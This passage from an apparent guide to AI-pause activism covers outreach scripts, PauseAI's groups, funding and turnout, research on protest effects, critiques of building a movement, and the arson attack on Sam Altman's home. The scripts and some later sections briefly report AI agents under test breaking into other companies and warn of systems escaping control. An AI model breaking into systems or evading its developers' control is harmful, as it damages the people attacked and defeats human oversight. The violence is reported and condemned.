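Both versions below make the same request and mention extinction, so a listener who agrees to help knows what the speaker fears. The version about jobs suits acquaintances and people who distrust talk of doom, but it only works if the opening is true of someone the speaker knows. The version that opens with extinction suits close friends and anyone who has asked what worries the speaker. People who want a pause would consider a kill switch law a small step, and they should say so if the listener asks.

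Opening with jobs:

> My niece is about to graduate, and the firm she hoped to join has stopped hiring trainees because AI does their work. The companies that sell it are now building systems that act on their own. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company. Many researchers think more powerful systems could escape our control and even kill everyone, which worries me more than the lost jobs do. I'm asking my representative to back a new version of the AI Kill Switch Act. Could you email yours tonight? I'll send you the link.

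Opening with extinction:

> I know this sounds strange, but I'm worried that AI could kill everyone. Companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at everything, and nobody has a reliable way to control one. Many researchers think the danger is real, though many others disagree. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company. I'm asking my representative to back a new version of the AI Kill Switch Act. Could you email yours tonight? I'll send you the link.

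## Joining protests and local groups

Someone who asks friends to email a representative will run out of friends to ask within a few weeks, but a group can reach strangers, contact the same politician every month, and organize protests while AI is in the news. PauseAI began in 2023 as one founder's chat server, and by October 2026 it had groups in 17 countries. The fullest account of how it works is *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by da Rui and Fournes. Fournes is PauseAI's chief executive, and the two wrote the paper in about June 2026 to raise money. Most of its figures come from PauseAI alone.

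### From a first meeting to running a chapter

Newcomers usually begin with an online call or a local meeting, and don't need to know much about AI. Pull The Plug, a British group launched in January 2026, wants the public to have more say over AI. Its *Let People Control AI* advertises a typical event, an evening in London on 2 December 2026 to make placards for a march three days later, with food and materials provided. The form for the march, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, offers roles such as outreach, music, filming, fundraising and running an event at a university.

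The next step is to take on a regular task. PauseAI has written guides to flyering, protesting and local organising, and has given projects more than €40,000 in small grants. Groups also save beginners time. One member of PauseAI Australia spent about six hours on a first email to a politician, then met a staff member who said AI policy was another department's business. The chapter now shares sample emails, and an experienced volunteer will join a newcomer's first meeting or go in their place.

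Some members go on to lead a group. PauseAI Germany starts new ones in roughly the same way each time:

1. A local leader comes forward, or the chapter finds one through existing AI safety and effective altruism groups.
2. A full-time volunteer plans the first event with people in the city, travels there, and helps with flyers and online publicity.
3. The chapter adds the new group to a monthly call and starts tracking its results.
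4. The chapter suggests topics and activities for later meetings, and keeps the group going if its leader leaves.

PauseAI's national chapters run their own campaigns, but they use its name under a licence that the global organisation can withdraw. Many chapter leaders trained at PauseAI's conferences. About 80 people from 15 countries attended the one in Brussels in February 2026, and some of them founded PauseAI Belgium within weeks.

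One software developer discovered PauseAI through a video and went to Brussels just a month later. He quit his job and has volunteered full-time since March. Benjamin Schmidt, who co-leads the German chapter, gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026). Their stories are probably not typical, since people who leave after one meeting rarely write about it.

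### PauseAI's money and record

PauseAI spent less than $600,000 in its first three years. The Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns against superintelligence, spent $17 million in 2024 alone. In June 2026, PauseAI had only enough money to last until October. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that $300,000 a year would keep it running, and that about $1 million would complete its team and pay for new chapters in Asia. At $300,000 a year, 50 gifts of $500 would fund one month.

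PauseAI was still active after October, at least in Britain, where its chapter held a march on 21 November. The chapter had faced an earlier funding deadline. Miller, who runs it, wrote that it cost about £100,000 a year and that the global organisation could fund it only until the end of June. A reader of *One year of PauseAI UK* asked whether this meant finding £25,000 within a month. It isn't clear who has funded either organisation since then. In late November Gates wanted new money to reach grassroots groups within weeks. Anyone about to join or donate can ask how many months of funding are left.

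PauseAI has organized a lot of activity for the money it spends. PauseAI France has more than 100 paying members, has paid staff, and started ten local groups in about six months. A campaign around an AI summit in India involved 12 chapters and produced thousands of emails to representatives in 14 countries. It is harder to find a policy that changed as a result, though eight members of the European Parliament attended a PauseAI conference there in February. Afterwards Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through Parliament, suggested limiting AI development beyond certain capability thresholds.

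Another member, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with PauseAI but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes take this as evidence that politicians need a constituency, meaning voters who are visibly organised around an issue and likely to remember it at an election. This is weak evidence, because asking for more public support is also a polite way to decline.

Participants have disputed one of PauseAI's claims. Da Rui and Fournes write that after a London march in February 2026, people who had joined because of other worries about AI came to demand a pause "of their own accord". A marcher replied that people at each table had only listed their concerns, and that the organisers had agreed on the demand before the march.

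Supporters also disagree about whether a pause needs a mass movement. One pointed out that the American government had banned Fable, an Anthropic model, without any visible public pressure. Fournes conceded that governments can act without public support, but replied that another administration can reverse such a decision just as quickly. Da Rui and Fournes also accept that countries agreed to hold back from human cloning without a mass movement, but they think AI is different because companies and governments have far stronger reasons to continue. If they are right, public pressure matters more for keeping a first emergency measure in place than for winning it.

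Location is another problem. PauseAI has no organised presence in China, and the American group, PauseAI US, is a separate organisation with its own leadership and three employees. One potential donor held back because they guessed, without evidence, that a treaty would be about three times as likely to go through if it originated with American rather than Australian policymakers. Even if the guess is right, an hour of campaigning in Australia could do as much good as one in the United States, because Australian politicians hear from so few people about AI. The staff member who met the Australian volunteer claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI.

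### How many people turn out

Protests against AI are growing but still small. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* estimated that the February march in London had 300 people at its peak. Pull The Plug counted 500 over the day, including an assembly afterwards. Yeni Şafak reported "hundreds" of protesters at the 21 November march, while ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026) put the number at roughly 1,000. Two weeks later, Pull The Plug held its March Against The Machines with support from Amnesty International and other groups, and Anews reported hundreds of protesters.

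| Protest | Turnout |
|---|---|
| PauseAI's first protest, May 2023 | A handful |
| PauseAI in London, summer 2025 | A few dozen |
| London, February 2026 | About 300 at its peak |
| Outside Anthropic, San Francisco, March 2026 | Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred |
| PauseAI UK in London, 21 November 2026 | Between hundreds and about 1,000 |
| Pull The Plug in London, 5 December 2026 | Hundreds |

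MIRI will hold its march on Washington only if 100,000 people pledge to come. Attendance at London marches grew from 300 in February to 1,000 in November, by the higher estimate. If it kept growing at that rate, a London march would reach 100,000 people in about autumn 2029. If the November march drew only 400, the same calculation gives about 2041. Both dates are too late for someone who expects a point of no return within 18 months.

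PauseAI's leaders expect growth to come in surges after alarming events, and they want a trained organisation in place beforehand. Such a surge came in September 2026. In the spring, about 200 people a month had applied to volunteer. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a reprinted Guardian report, says that sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the break-in at Hugging Face. They reached 681 in the week when Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, warned that superintelligence "could kill us all by the end of the decade". PauseAI held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week.

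A half-hour welcome call with each of those 681 people would take one person more than eight working weeks. Da Rui and Fournes had already written in June that newcomers were arriving faster than the organisation could take them in. If the November march really drew 1,000 people, some of the September recruits probably remained involved, but nobody has published how many stayed.

A march also spreads its effect thinly among politicians. Britain has 650 parliamentary seats, so 1,000 marchers from all over the country would include an average of one or two constituents per MP. Ten constituents who visit their MP together would get much more of that MP's attention, which is a good reason to join a local group even for someone who enjoys marches.

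### Campaigns against data centres

Local campaigns against data centres have much clearer results than marches. Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the AI security company 10a Labs, found that between May 2024 and March 2025 local opposition in the United States blocked projects worth $18 billion and delayed others worth $46 billion. Over the next three months, it counted $98 billion blocked or delayed. These totals use the projects' announced values, so a few very large projects can dominate them, and some projects might have failed anyway for lack of power or money.

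Opponents of a data centre know which officials to persuade and by when, and they can recruit neighbours who already know one another. Companies plan at least 21 data centres in Scotland. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a charity better known for defending green belt land, has grown there from 400 supporters to 4,000, while Pull The Plug has about 300 members. The charity's supporters study cooling systems and the power grid, and file freedom of information requests. A newcomer can do useful work in the first week by reading a planning application and finding the deadline for comments.

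Stopping a data centre is a modest achievement for someone worried about extinction. Nearly three-quarters of the first American total were delays, and a company that loses in one town can apply in another. Joining a local campaign makes most sense for people who live near a proposed site and have their own reasons to object. They will also meet people who know how to get a good turnout at a public hearing. Campaigners against local data centres in Manchester, Devon and Cardiff joined the London march on 5 December.

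### What turnout does to votes

It is hard to measure what a protest achieves, because rallies are biggest where people already support the cause. If a town holds a large rally and later votes the same way, the rally may have changed nothing. Economists have used the weather to get around this. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Madestam, Shoag, Veuger and Yanagizawa-Drott studied the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009. They compared places where rain was equally likely on that date but fell in only some of them. Rain kept people at home, and a wet day in April 2009 should have had no other effect on an election in November 2010. Any later gap in votes between wet and dry places should therefore come from turnout:

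*Votes gained per protester = difference in votes ÷ difference in turnout*

The study found that each extra protester produced well over one extra Republican vote. To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, if dry counties had 400 more protesters on average than wet ones and later cast 3,000 more Republican votes, each extra protester would have added 7.5 votes. Places with good weather also had a stronger local movement afterwards, and their representatives voted more conservatively in Congress. One weakness is that rain falls on whole regions at once, so hundreds of counties provide far fewer independent comparisons than they seem to.

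Hungerman and Moorthy used the same method in *Every Day Is Earth Day* to study the first Earth Day, in April 1970. Where the weather was unusually bad, people were less supportive of environmental protection 10 to 20 years later, especially those who had been at school in 1970. The political scientist Omar Wasow used rain to study the violent protests of 1968, and found that the protests moved white voters towards the Republicans. Turnout therefore helps only if the event stays peaceful.

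The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to AI. The Tea Party held hundreds of rallies on one day about taxes and government spending, issues voters already understood, and a major party wanted its supporters' votes. About 20 million people took part in Earth Day. A march of 1,000 people in one city is much smaller, and no party has made AI risk its issue.

The Tea Party rallies left behind stronger local organisations, which kept campaigning until the election, and this effect may carry over better to AI protests. A small AI march could also strengthen local groups if its organisers collected people's contact details and invited them to a meeting near home. Pull The Plug's sign-up form requires a postcode, so it can invite people to nearby meetings. Organisers who only count the crowd and post photographs lose most of that benefit.

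### Four signals that politicians notice

The sociologist Charles Tilly studied how movements get taken seriously, and argued that they have to display four things:

- Worthiness, such as sober behaviour and the presence of respected people.
- Unity, such as shared banners, songs and demands.
- Numbers, such as full streets and long petitions.
- Commitment, such as marching in bad weather or giving up something valuable.

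Da Rui and Fournes use this list to answer people who fear that many clumsy letters will put politicians off. They argue that the letters show numbers and commitment, and that experienced volunteers who meet politicians can show worthiness. Tilly's list comes from the history of movements and doesn't measure how much each signal matters. Still, it's a useful guide for a small group, which can't draw a large crowd but can look respectable, agree on one demand and keep turning up.

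The signals can also conflict. Broad coalitions should bring more people, but those people want different things. PauseAI UK's November march called for a pause in developing advanced AI. The December march had well-known backers and broader demands about regulation, jobs and the environment, but newspapers reported no higher turnout. The marches were within two weeks of each other and may have competed for the same supporters, so this is only weak evidence that a narrow demand doesn't have to reduce turnout.

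Costumes and props create a similar problem, because they attract cameras but make a protest easier to dismiss. Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, mocked the September protests in San Francisco, Bellevue and Poland. A hostile writer would probably have found something to mock anyway, but a placard with a clear request is harder to mock.

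### Who turns up and who stays

Belief in a cause alone doesn't explain who joins a campaign. In 1964, Freedom Summer recruited students, mostly white and from the North, to help register Black voters in Mississippi. Klansmen murdered three civil rights workers as the campaign began. Doug McAdam compared about 720 applicants who went with about 240 who withdrew. Both groups believed in the cause, but those who went had more friends who were also going, more experience of activism, and more memberships in other organisations.

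A Saturday march is far safer than going to Mississippi was, so many people will march without knowing anyone there. Friends probably matter more for the regular work that follows, and may also matter more when an issue is unfamiliar, because people who have never met anyone in a movement can easily feel foolish joining it. If so, many of the 681 people who signed up with PauseAI in one week, most of them because of headlines, will stop taking part unless someone contacts them personally. The simplest way for a newcomer to apply this is to take a friend to the first meeting.

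Hahrie Han's *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014) examined why some local chapters of two American associations got many more people involved than others. Some chapters relied on what Han calls lone wolves, volunteers who did the work themselves. Others mobilised, which meant asking as many people as possible to do something quick. The most active chapters mobilised but also organised, training members to take responsibility and lead others.

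Humans in Control, which Gates founded in January 2026, tries to do this with what it calls a snowflake model. Paid staff train volunteer leaders, who recruit and lead their own teams. If three staff members each train five leaders, and each leader has a team of eight, 135 volunteers take part and nobody supervises more than eight people. But if five of the 15 leaders quit, 40 people lose the person who kept them involved.

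Humans in Control says it is too early to know whether its volunteers will stay and run teams without close staff support. Its plan is also slow, since it mainly wants to influence the 2028 presidential primaries so that the next president acts on AI in early 2029. Someone who expects a crisis sooner has more reason to choose a group that is already contacting politicians. But the September surge suggests that even fast campaigns need trained organisers, because a small staff can't welcome hundreds of newcomers in a week.

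Han's findings come from established associations, which already have members to train. A new AI group has to recruit people first, so it will spend more of its time on flyers and public events. This outreach has become easier. When Miller handed out flyers outside Brixton station in London, people came up to talk every few minutes, and Miller called it the easiest flyering the group had ever done.

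### How groups fail, and early signs of it

Local groups often depend on one or two people. According to da Rui and Fournes, some PauseAI groups ended because a main volunteer became busy or moved away. A newcomer can ask at the second meeting who would run the next one if the leader were ill, and who else can log in to the mailing list. If nobody else can do either, offering to share one of those jobs could be the most useful thing the newcomer does that month.

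Groups also waste time when nobody has a clear task. PauseAI's first team retreat produced no clear results. About 20 people used to shape the group's direction, with different people at each meeting. Until 2026, PauseAI couldn't count how many people took part in its campaigns. A newcomer should leave a meeting with something to do, a date for it and the name of someone who will ask how it went. If that doesn't happen by the third meeting, it is reasonable to try another group.

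Exhaustion is harder to spot, because the tired members are often the most impressive. If two members of a group of 12 each work 20 hours a week and the other ten work one hour each, the group loses 80% of its work when those two burn out. Warning signs include messages sent late at night, leaders who redo other people's work, and nobody taking a month off. It helps to offer a fixed amount of time, such as three hours a week until Easter, and then decide again. People who are thinking of quitting a job to volunteer should first work out how many months they can live without pay. Fournes, for example, worked unpaid at PauseAI for two years.

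A healthy group can close if it loses its funding. An anonymous person who works in the AI industry funds Pull The Plug, so newcomers could ask what would happen if that person stopped giving. In June a reader asked PauseAI what would happen to volunteers' projects if its money ran out in October. Good groups should have an answer before anyone takes on a long project.

Newcomers should also find out what kinds of action a group takes before signing up, especially if an arrest would harm their job or immigration status. Pull The Plug interrupts industry events, which PauseAI refuses to do, and in August an American protester was jailed for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters. People who can't risk arrest can still make placards, phone newcomers or book buses.

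## Keeping a mass response accurate and on its purpose

A protest group can obey the law and still lose control of what its supporters ask for, what they say in its name and which other groups the public confuses it with. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argued that these problems are serious enough that people worried about catastrophe shouldn't build a popular movement. He expected members to cling to outdated demands and drift towards other causes. He also thought that funded organising would make genuine public concern look manufactured, and that protesters would damage experts' credibility. Da Rui and Fournes replied for PauseAI in 2026, and events in both years help to test the two positions.

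### Demands that go out of date

People who join a movement usually commit to a general idea and a specific demand, and they judge the movement by whether it wins that demand. Leicht argues that changing the demand later can feel like a betrayal and split the members. But useful AI policies change because companies keep changing how they build AI. He gives two examples of demands that would already be unworkable: a pause at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and a rule for models trained with more than about 10²⁵ calculations.

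A limit on training calculations stops working when companies learn to train more efficiently. If training a dangerous model takes 3 × 10²⁵ calculations today and a tenth as many in two years, the model will fall below the limit without becoming any safer. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, a statement of ControlAI's policy by Leahy and Alfour, says that training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, may have cost about $43,000 and that an equivalent now costs about $73 to train. Some of that 590-fold drop probably comes from cheaper hardware.

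Leicht adds that supporters can't see whether a new demand is working. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits without confusing anyone. Nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction that way, and some apparent victories may not reduce that risk. In 2026, for example, Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos model from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Campaigners could have called that a win, but Anthropic still had the model, and Leahy and Alfour write that unauthorised people gained access to it.

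Da Rui and Fournes agree that a pause is only a means, and say they would back a better one if it appeared. They answer that a movement cannot rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options", so it needs one simple demand while specialists work out the details. They borrow a scheme from Bill Moyer, an American campaign strategist, who thought that lasting movements need four kinds of participant:

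- Citizens, who understand the problem and treat concern about it as normal.
- Reformers, who work inside institutions and draft policy.
- Change agents, who organise citizens and build support over time.
- Rebels, who force the issue onto the agenda through defiance.

PauseAI sees itself as a change agent and sees ControlAI and MIRI as reformers. On this view, specialists argue the case, and supporters' letters only have to show that voters care. These roles come from Moyer's scheme, which da Rui and Fournes acknowledge is a rule of thumb drawn from experience.

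So far, PauseAI's broad demand has lasted better than Leicht's examples. It asks for a pause in developing more powerful general AI and sets no numerical threshold, so it didn't become outdated when companies passed GPT-4. By September 2026 the heads of the leading companies were talking about slowing down. The weakness of a broad demand is that legislators vote on specific bills. If Congress takes up a kill switch law, PauseAI's supporters will have to decide whether to welcome it as a first step or reject it as a substitute for a pause. Leicht expects that kind of argument to divide them.

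He also points to Britain's campaign to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives around a single policy. Their support didn't transfer to other issues, and the UK Independence Party did poorly after the referendum. This matters for PauseAI, which wants voters to keep defending a pause after governments agree to one. Supporters who joined for different reasons may stop campaigning once they've won.

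### When other causes bring in the members

Leicht thinks few people will join a movement because of complicated arguments about losing control of AI. He therefore expects organisers to recruit through jobs, the environment and dislike of technology companies, and those causes have simpler demands and more supporters. He thinks the movement could be an "everything bagel" of populist commitments by the 2028 election. Politicians could then satisfy it with a law that visibly regulates AI but does almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

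PauseAI's own volunteers see the risk. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. He said the group keeps its message to politicians and journalists on extinction, and sticks to facts when data centres come up. Another commenter on da Rui and Fournes's post had seen much less of this focus in Britain. PauseAI also ran an international campaign in 2026 that used job losses to introduce the subject. Its French chapter recruited six partner organisations for the campaign and sent an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers.

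PauseAI UK still called for a pause at its November march, after a year of recruiting through other concerns, so this doesn't amount to capture. Keeping to that goal will be harder if a partner with ten times as many members offers to share a platform.

Companies could also take control of the regulation a movement wins. One commenter passed on an argument that a movement creates political will, which better-organised interests then use. The argument's example is the Interstate Commerce Commission, an American regulator that critics say the industries it supervised came to control. Rules written this way could protect the largest AI companies from competitors without reducing the danger. Another reader replied that this is an argument against any attempt at regulation, with or without a movement. That is mostly right, though private negotiations may be easier to protect from company influence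 than a public campaign.

PauseAI's safeguards come mainly from how it is organised. Every national chapter adopts the same mission, positions and code of conduct, and may add to them but not contradict them. Local groups pass requests from regional media to their national chapter, and important requests go to the global communications director. If a chapter abandons the mission, the global organisation can withdraw its licence to use the name.

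A rule like this is useful because any one chapter can embarrass all the others. PauseAI has groups in 17 countries. If each had an independent 2% chance in a given year of publicly backing something that contradicts the shared demand, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.98¹⁷, or about 29%. The licence doesn't prevent this, but it lets the other chapters respond. In June 2026 the global organisation had not yet taken control of all the chapters' web addresses and social media accounts, so a chapter that broke away might have kept its audience.

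Experienced members can also catch problems that a charter misses. One volunteer proposed guidelines to help investors avoid companies that add to catastrophic risk. Within minutes, a representative of another chapter, who had worked on climate campaigns, warned that companies might set up a sham scheme of their own, as polluters had done. This is PauseAI's own account of a single meeting, but it's a good reason to include people who have campaigned on other issues.

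### Alliances over jobs, children and data centres

Some campaigners think a movement that sticks this closely to its purpose will stay too small to matter. Alex McCoy, who works on alliances with the left at the American advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that whichever organised constituencies turn up will shape the law. On this view, job losses, surveillance and harm to children all arise because a few investors and executives hold great power and answer to nobody. John Sherman, who runs a group that explains extinction risk to the public, calls these issues "side roads" to the destination.

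Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks alliances need a shared aim as well as a shared opponent. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, she says climate groups with very different methods could work together because they all wanted to slow and reverse global heating. Screenwriters who strike over AI, neighbours who oppose a data centre and researchers who fear superintelligence have no common aim. Rogers suggests that their groups meet regularly to look for one. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, expects instead that passionate people who understand the problem poorly would overwhelm the safety advocates, and gives the dispute over data centres' water use as an example.

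ControlAI turned down the most obvious alliance. Leahy and Alfour explain why it doesn't support an American ban on new data centres:

1. Companies already have many data centres, and could put the money they saved into better algorithms that need less computing.
2. They could build abroad, for example in the United Arab Emirates.
3. Foreign companies, including Chinese ones that openly pursue superintelligence, could carry on.
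4. The United States would give up computing power that its economy and armed forces use, with no assurance that anyone would do the same.

They want an international ban on superintelligence that countries verify and enforce. Its terms would take effect only once enough countries had joined, so no country would have to go first.

These are good reasons to think an American ban wouldn't be enough, but weaker reasons to think it wouldn't help, because even a temporary delay can be valuable. Suppose again that each extra year before dangerous AI arrives lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. A ban that delayed it by three months would lower the risk by half a point. But the ban would do more harm than good if it also handed the lead to less careful developers and that raised the risk by more than half a point. Whether a ban would help therefore depends on how much work would move abroad and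 who would do it, which neither ControlAI nor the supporters of a ban can measure in advance.

ControlAI can also refuse allies more easily than most groups can, because it works mainly through briefings. It says it has given more than 100 to members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025. A group that depends on filling a street or a public hearing loses much more by turning away people who oppose data centres, because those people are already organised and live near one another.

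A compromise is to accept people with any motive but keep the demand fixed. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that the group welcomes anyone worried about AI for any reason, as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. Separate organisations can likewise back the same bill for their own reasons. For example, a parents' association and a PauseAI chapter might both support a bill requiring outside tests of powerful models before release. The parents want to know what a chatbot might tell a 12-year-old, and the chapter wants to know whether the model can escape its developer's control. If legislators drop the tests and keep only an age limit, the parents may still have won something, but the chapter has not and should tell its members so.

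Leicht prefers alliances of this looser kind, among narrow groups that each speak for a real constituency. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. Unions could speak for workers, and artists' groups for people who want to protect their copyright. Such groups are harder to capture because their aims are specific, and a scandal in one does less damage to researchers who study loss of control. But his plan doesn't require any group to ask for limits on superintelligence, so they could all get the laws they want without reducing that danger.

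Experts working without a movement have also lost some of what they won. Transformer points out that President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required some transparency from AI developers, and that by late 2025 the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay parts of its AI Act. ControlAI's British campaign is the best recent case for making a narrow demand. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, the campaign was followed by two House of Lords debates on superintelligence and extinction, and MPs won approval for another debate in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second chamber. But debates don't bind companies, and a later government can ignore them as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order.

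### When support looks manufactured

Leicht bases his argument about manufactured support on the defeat of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. He credits the defeat to popular opposition, channelled by figures such as Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Senator Marsha Blackburn. He thinks senators took this opposition seriously because it was plainly genuine. If safety funders had spent the previous year building a movement on the populist right, supporters of the moratorium could have traced the opposition to them and dismissed it. In his view, politicians care about the much larger number of people whom 5,000 activists seem to represent, not about the activists' own votes.

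Organising does weaken that signal. Suppose an office receives 200 letters about AI. If one worried constituent in 100 writes unprompted, the letters represent 20,000 worried people. If a campaign with a one-minute tool gets one in ten to write, they represent only 2,000.

PauseAI's best answer is that politicians no longer have to guess public opinion from their mail, because polls in 2026 showed that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. Polls don't show who will remember the issue at an election. An organised group can help to show that, especially if its members do things that are hard to fake, such as giving up an afternoon to visit a politician's office.

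The moratorium fight doesn't settle the question, because PauseAI US and other organisers also took part without discrediting the callers. Leicht notes that PauseAI's contribution was tiny next to Bannon's, so opponents had little reason to attack it.

They have more reason now, and Leicht was right that the accusation would come. The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed efforts to warn the public as propaganda paid for by "unaccountable dark money". PauseAI's largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), so a critic can find a link in minutes. But there is little sign that the accusation has hurt the movement much. Pro-safety campaign groups did well in the November midterms. Their opponents had raised far more than PauseAI ever has, so they were in a poor position to complain about money. The closest thing to evidence for Leicht's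 fear comes from Britain, where one MP's staff stopped answering click-to-send campaigns.

A group can make the accusation less damaging by naming its funders before a journalist does. It can also ask supporters to add their own reasons and to mention that a campaign prompted them to write.

### What radical groups do to moderate ones

Leicht's last objection is that the public will judge every expert on AI risk by the most embarrassing protester. A movement's most confrontational members can help its moderates by making them look reasonable in comparison, or harm them by making the whole cause look dangerous. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect.

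*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. People supported a moderate group more when the same movement also contained a radical one. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, produced this effect, but radical goals did not. The moderate group seemed less extreme by contrast with the radical one.

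Later results are less clear. Dasch and colleagues ran similar studies of environmental protest in Britain and the United States in 2024. They found that a radical flank can raise support for moderate groups while lowering support for the radical group itself, and that people who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the tactics. In *Replication of The Radical Flank*, a student project that set out to repeat the work, Kane (2025) describes the overall evidence as mixed. All of these experiments measure what people think just after reading about a protest, not how they vote. Wasow's study of 1968 suggests that violent protest can lose votes.

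Supporters of disruption cite Insulate Britain more often than any other case. In 2021 its members sat on major roads to demand that the government insulate homes. Drivers were furious, and the group later declared that its direct action had failed. But Social Change Lab credits the blockades with a massive rise in attention to home insulation, after which more moderate groups gained ground and won real policy changes. Household energy bills were also soaring by then, which would have drawn attention to insulation anyway. The protesters also had an advantage that AI campaigners lack, since the government could meet much of their demand just by spending money.

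Leicht knows this research, but replies that moderates benefit only when the public can tell them apart from the radicals. The AI groups are hard to tell apart because PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI have similar names, and Stop AI's two founders used to belong to PauseAI. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, told Goldman that she had thrown them out because they wanted to break the law.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a moderate group gains 3 points of support among people who can tell it from a radical one and loses 6 points among people who can't. It gains support overall only if more than two-thirds of the public can tell the two apart. Most people have probably never heard of either group, so the share is likely far lower.

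Moderate groups can also be confused with one another. A commenter on da Rui and Fournes's post complained that Elmore had repeatedly made personal attacks on him and other safety advocates on social media, and that neither PauseAI nor PauseAI US would object. An employee of PauseAI US defended her for telling people at AI companies that their work is morally wrong, and another reader found much of what she wrote appealing. PauseAI opened its post by saying that PauseAI US is a separate organisation with a different approach. Another commenter observed that the public will credit and blame each group for what the other does unless one changes its name.

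### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas at the company's headquarters soon afterwards. In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) swore that the bomb set fire to the top of a driveway gate, and that about 80 minutes later the man struck the headquarters' glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Officers found incendiary devices and kerosene on him, along with a document that discussed human extinction and listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors.

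These remain allegations. The man pleaded not guilty in May to attempted murder and attempted arson (Newsday, 2026), and he also faces federal charges. His lawyer said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). In June police were still trying to find out whether he had help, and were looking for a woman who had phoned his hotel on his behalf (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026).

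He had limited contact with campaign groups. PauseAI said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. He had held no role and attended no events. Stop AI said that he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when someone told him it would.

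Both groups condemned the attack, as did the Future of Life Institute on the day it happened. PauseAI banned him, and a moderator began deleting his messages, as PauseAI routinely does when it bans someone. Colleagues stopped the deletion when they realised that investigators might need the messages. PauseAI later wrote in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* that such violence is contrary to its aims and, more importantly, morally wrong.

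Some people in the tech industry blamed critics of AI for inspiring the attack. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised these groups, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise young and anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation with people who want to destroy technology by force. He said the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the nineteenth century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints.

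If prosecutors are right about the document, ideas about extinction probably influenced whom he chose to attack, which is a serious matter for anyone who spreads those ideas. That doesn't show that the message caused the violence, because nobody knows what an acutely ill young man would have done without hearing it. Many people have heard the same warnings, and one case can't show whether they are more likely to commit violence than people who haven't. Transformer compares these warnings with those about climate change, where decades of predicted disaster have not led to the attacks on oil executives that one would expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people.

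Local grievances can also motivate violence over AI. Three days earlier, according to Duffy in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, someone had fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman after the approval of a data centre in his district, and left a note that read "no data centers". Groups that open with local grievances to avoid talking about extinction therefore still face the risk of violence.

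The case is also awkward for PauseAI, which argues that peaceful movements make violence less likely because frightened people who act alone have nobody to urge restraint. This man had found a peaceful movement two years earlier, and it didn't stop him. Friends in a local group might have helped him more than a chat server did, but that is speculation. The case is at least a reason to phone people who post in despair and invite them to an event.

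The attack hasn't visibly ruined the cause, since PauseAI's sign-ups still surged in the autumn. The sociologist Doug McAdam told Duffy that radical outbursts can give a movement's moderates more credibility. Telling whether this happened, or whether concern grew in spite of the attack, would require surveys from just before and just after it.

Every conversation about extinction should include the practical argument against violence as well as the moral one. Several companies in more than one country are trying to build superintelligence, so hurting an executive wouldn't stop the work. It would win the industry sympathy and give governments a reason to treat campaigners as a threat.

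### Checks an organiser can use

The group should decide who can change its demand before a surge of new members arrives. If an open meeting of 25 people can change it by a simple majority, 13 people who joined last month could do so. A better rule would require a two-thirds vote of members who have been active for six months, at two meetings a month apart. The group should also review the demand every January and after any major new law, since Leicht is right that good policies expire. Members can ask an outsider who knows the policy whether each version would make catastrophe less likely if it passed and nothing else did.

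Even with a charter, organisers need a way to check whether the group has drifted. Every few months, someone can read the group's last 20 posts and emails and count how many mention both the demand and the risk behind it. A fall from 15 to 6 would be hard to dismiss. If the group deliberately opens with jobs or data centres, the count should also cover whether it ever gets to the main point.

Anyone who speaks for the group should be able to explain these things in their own words:

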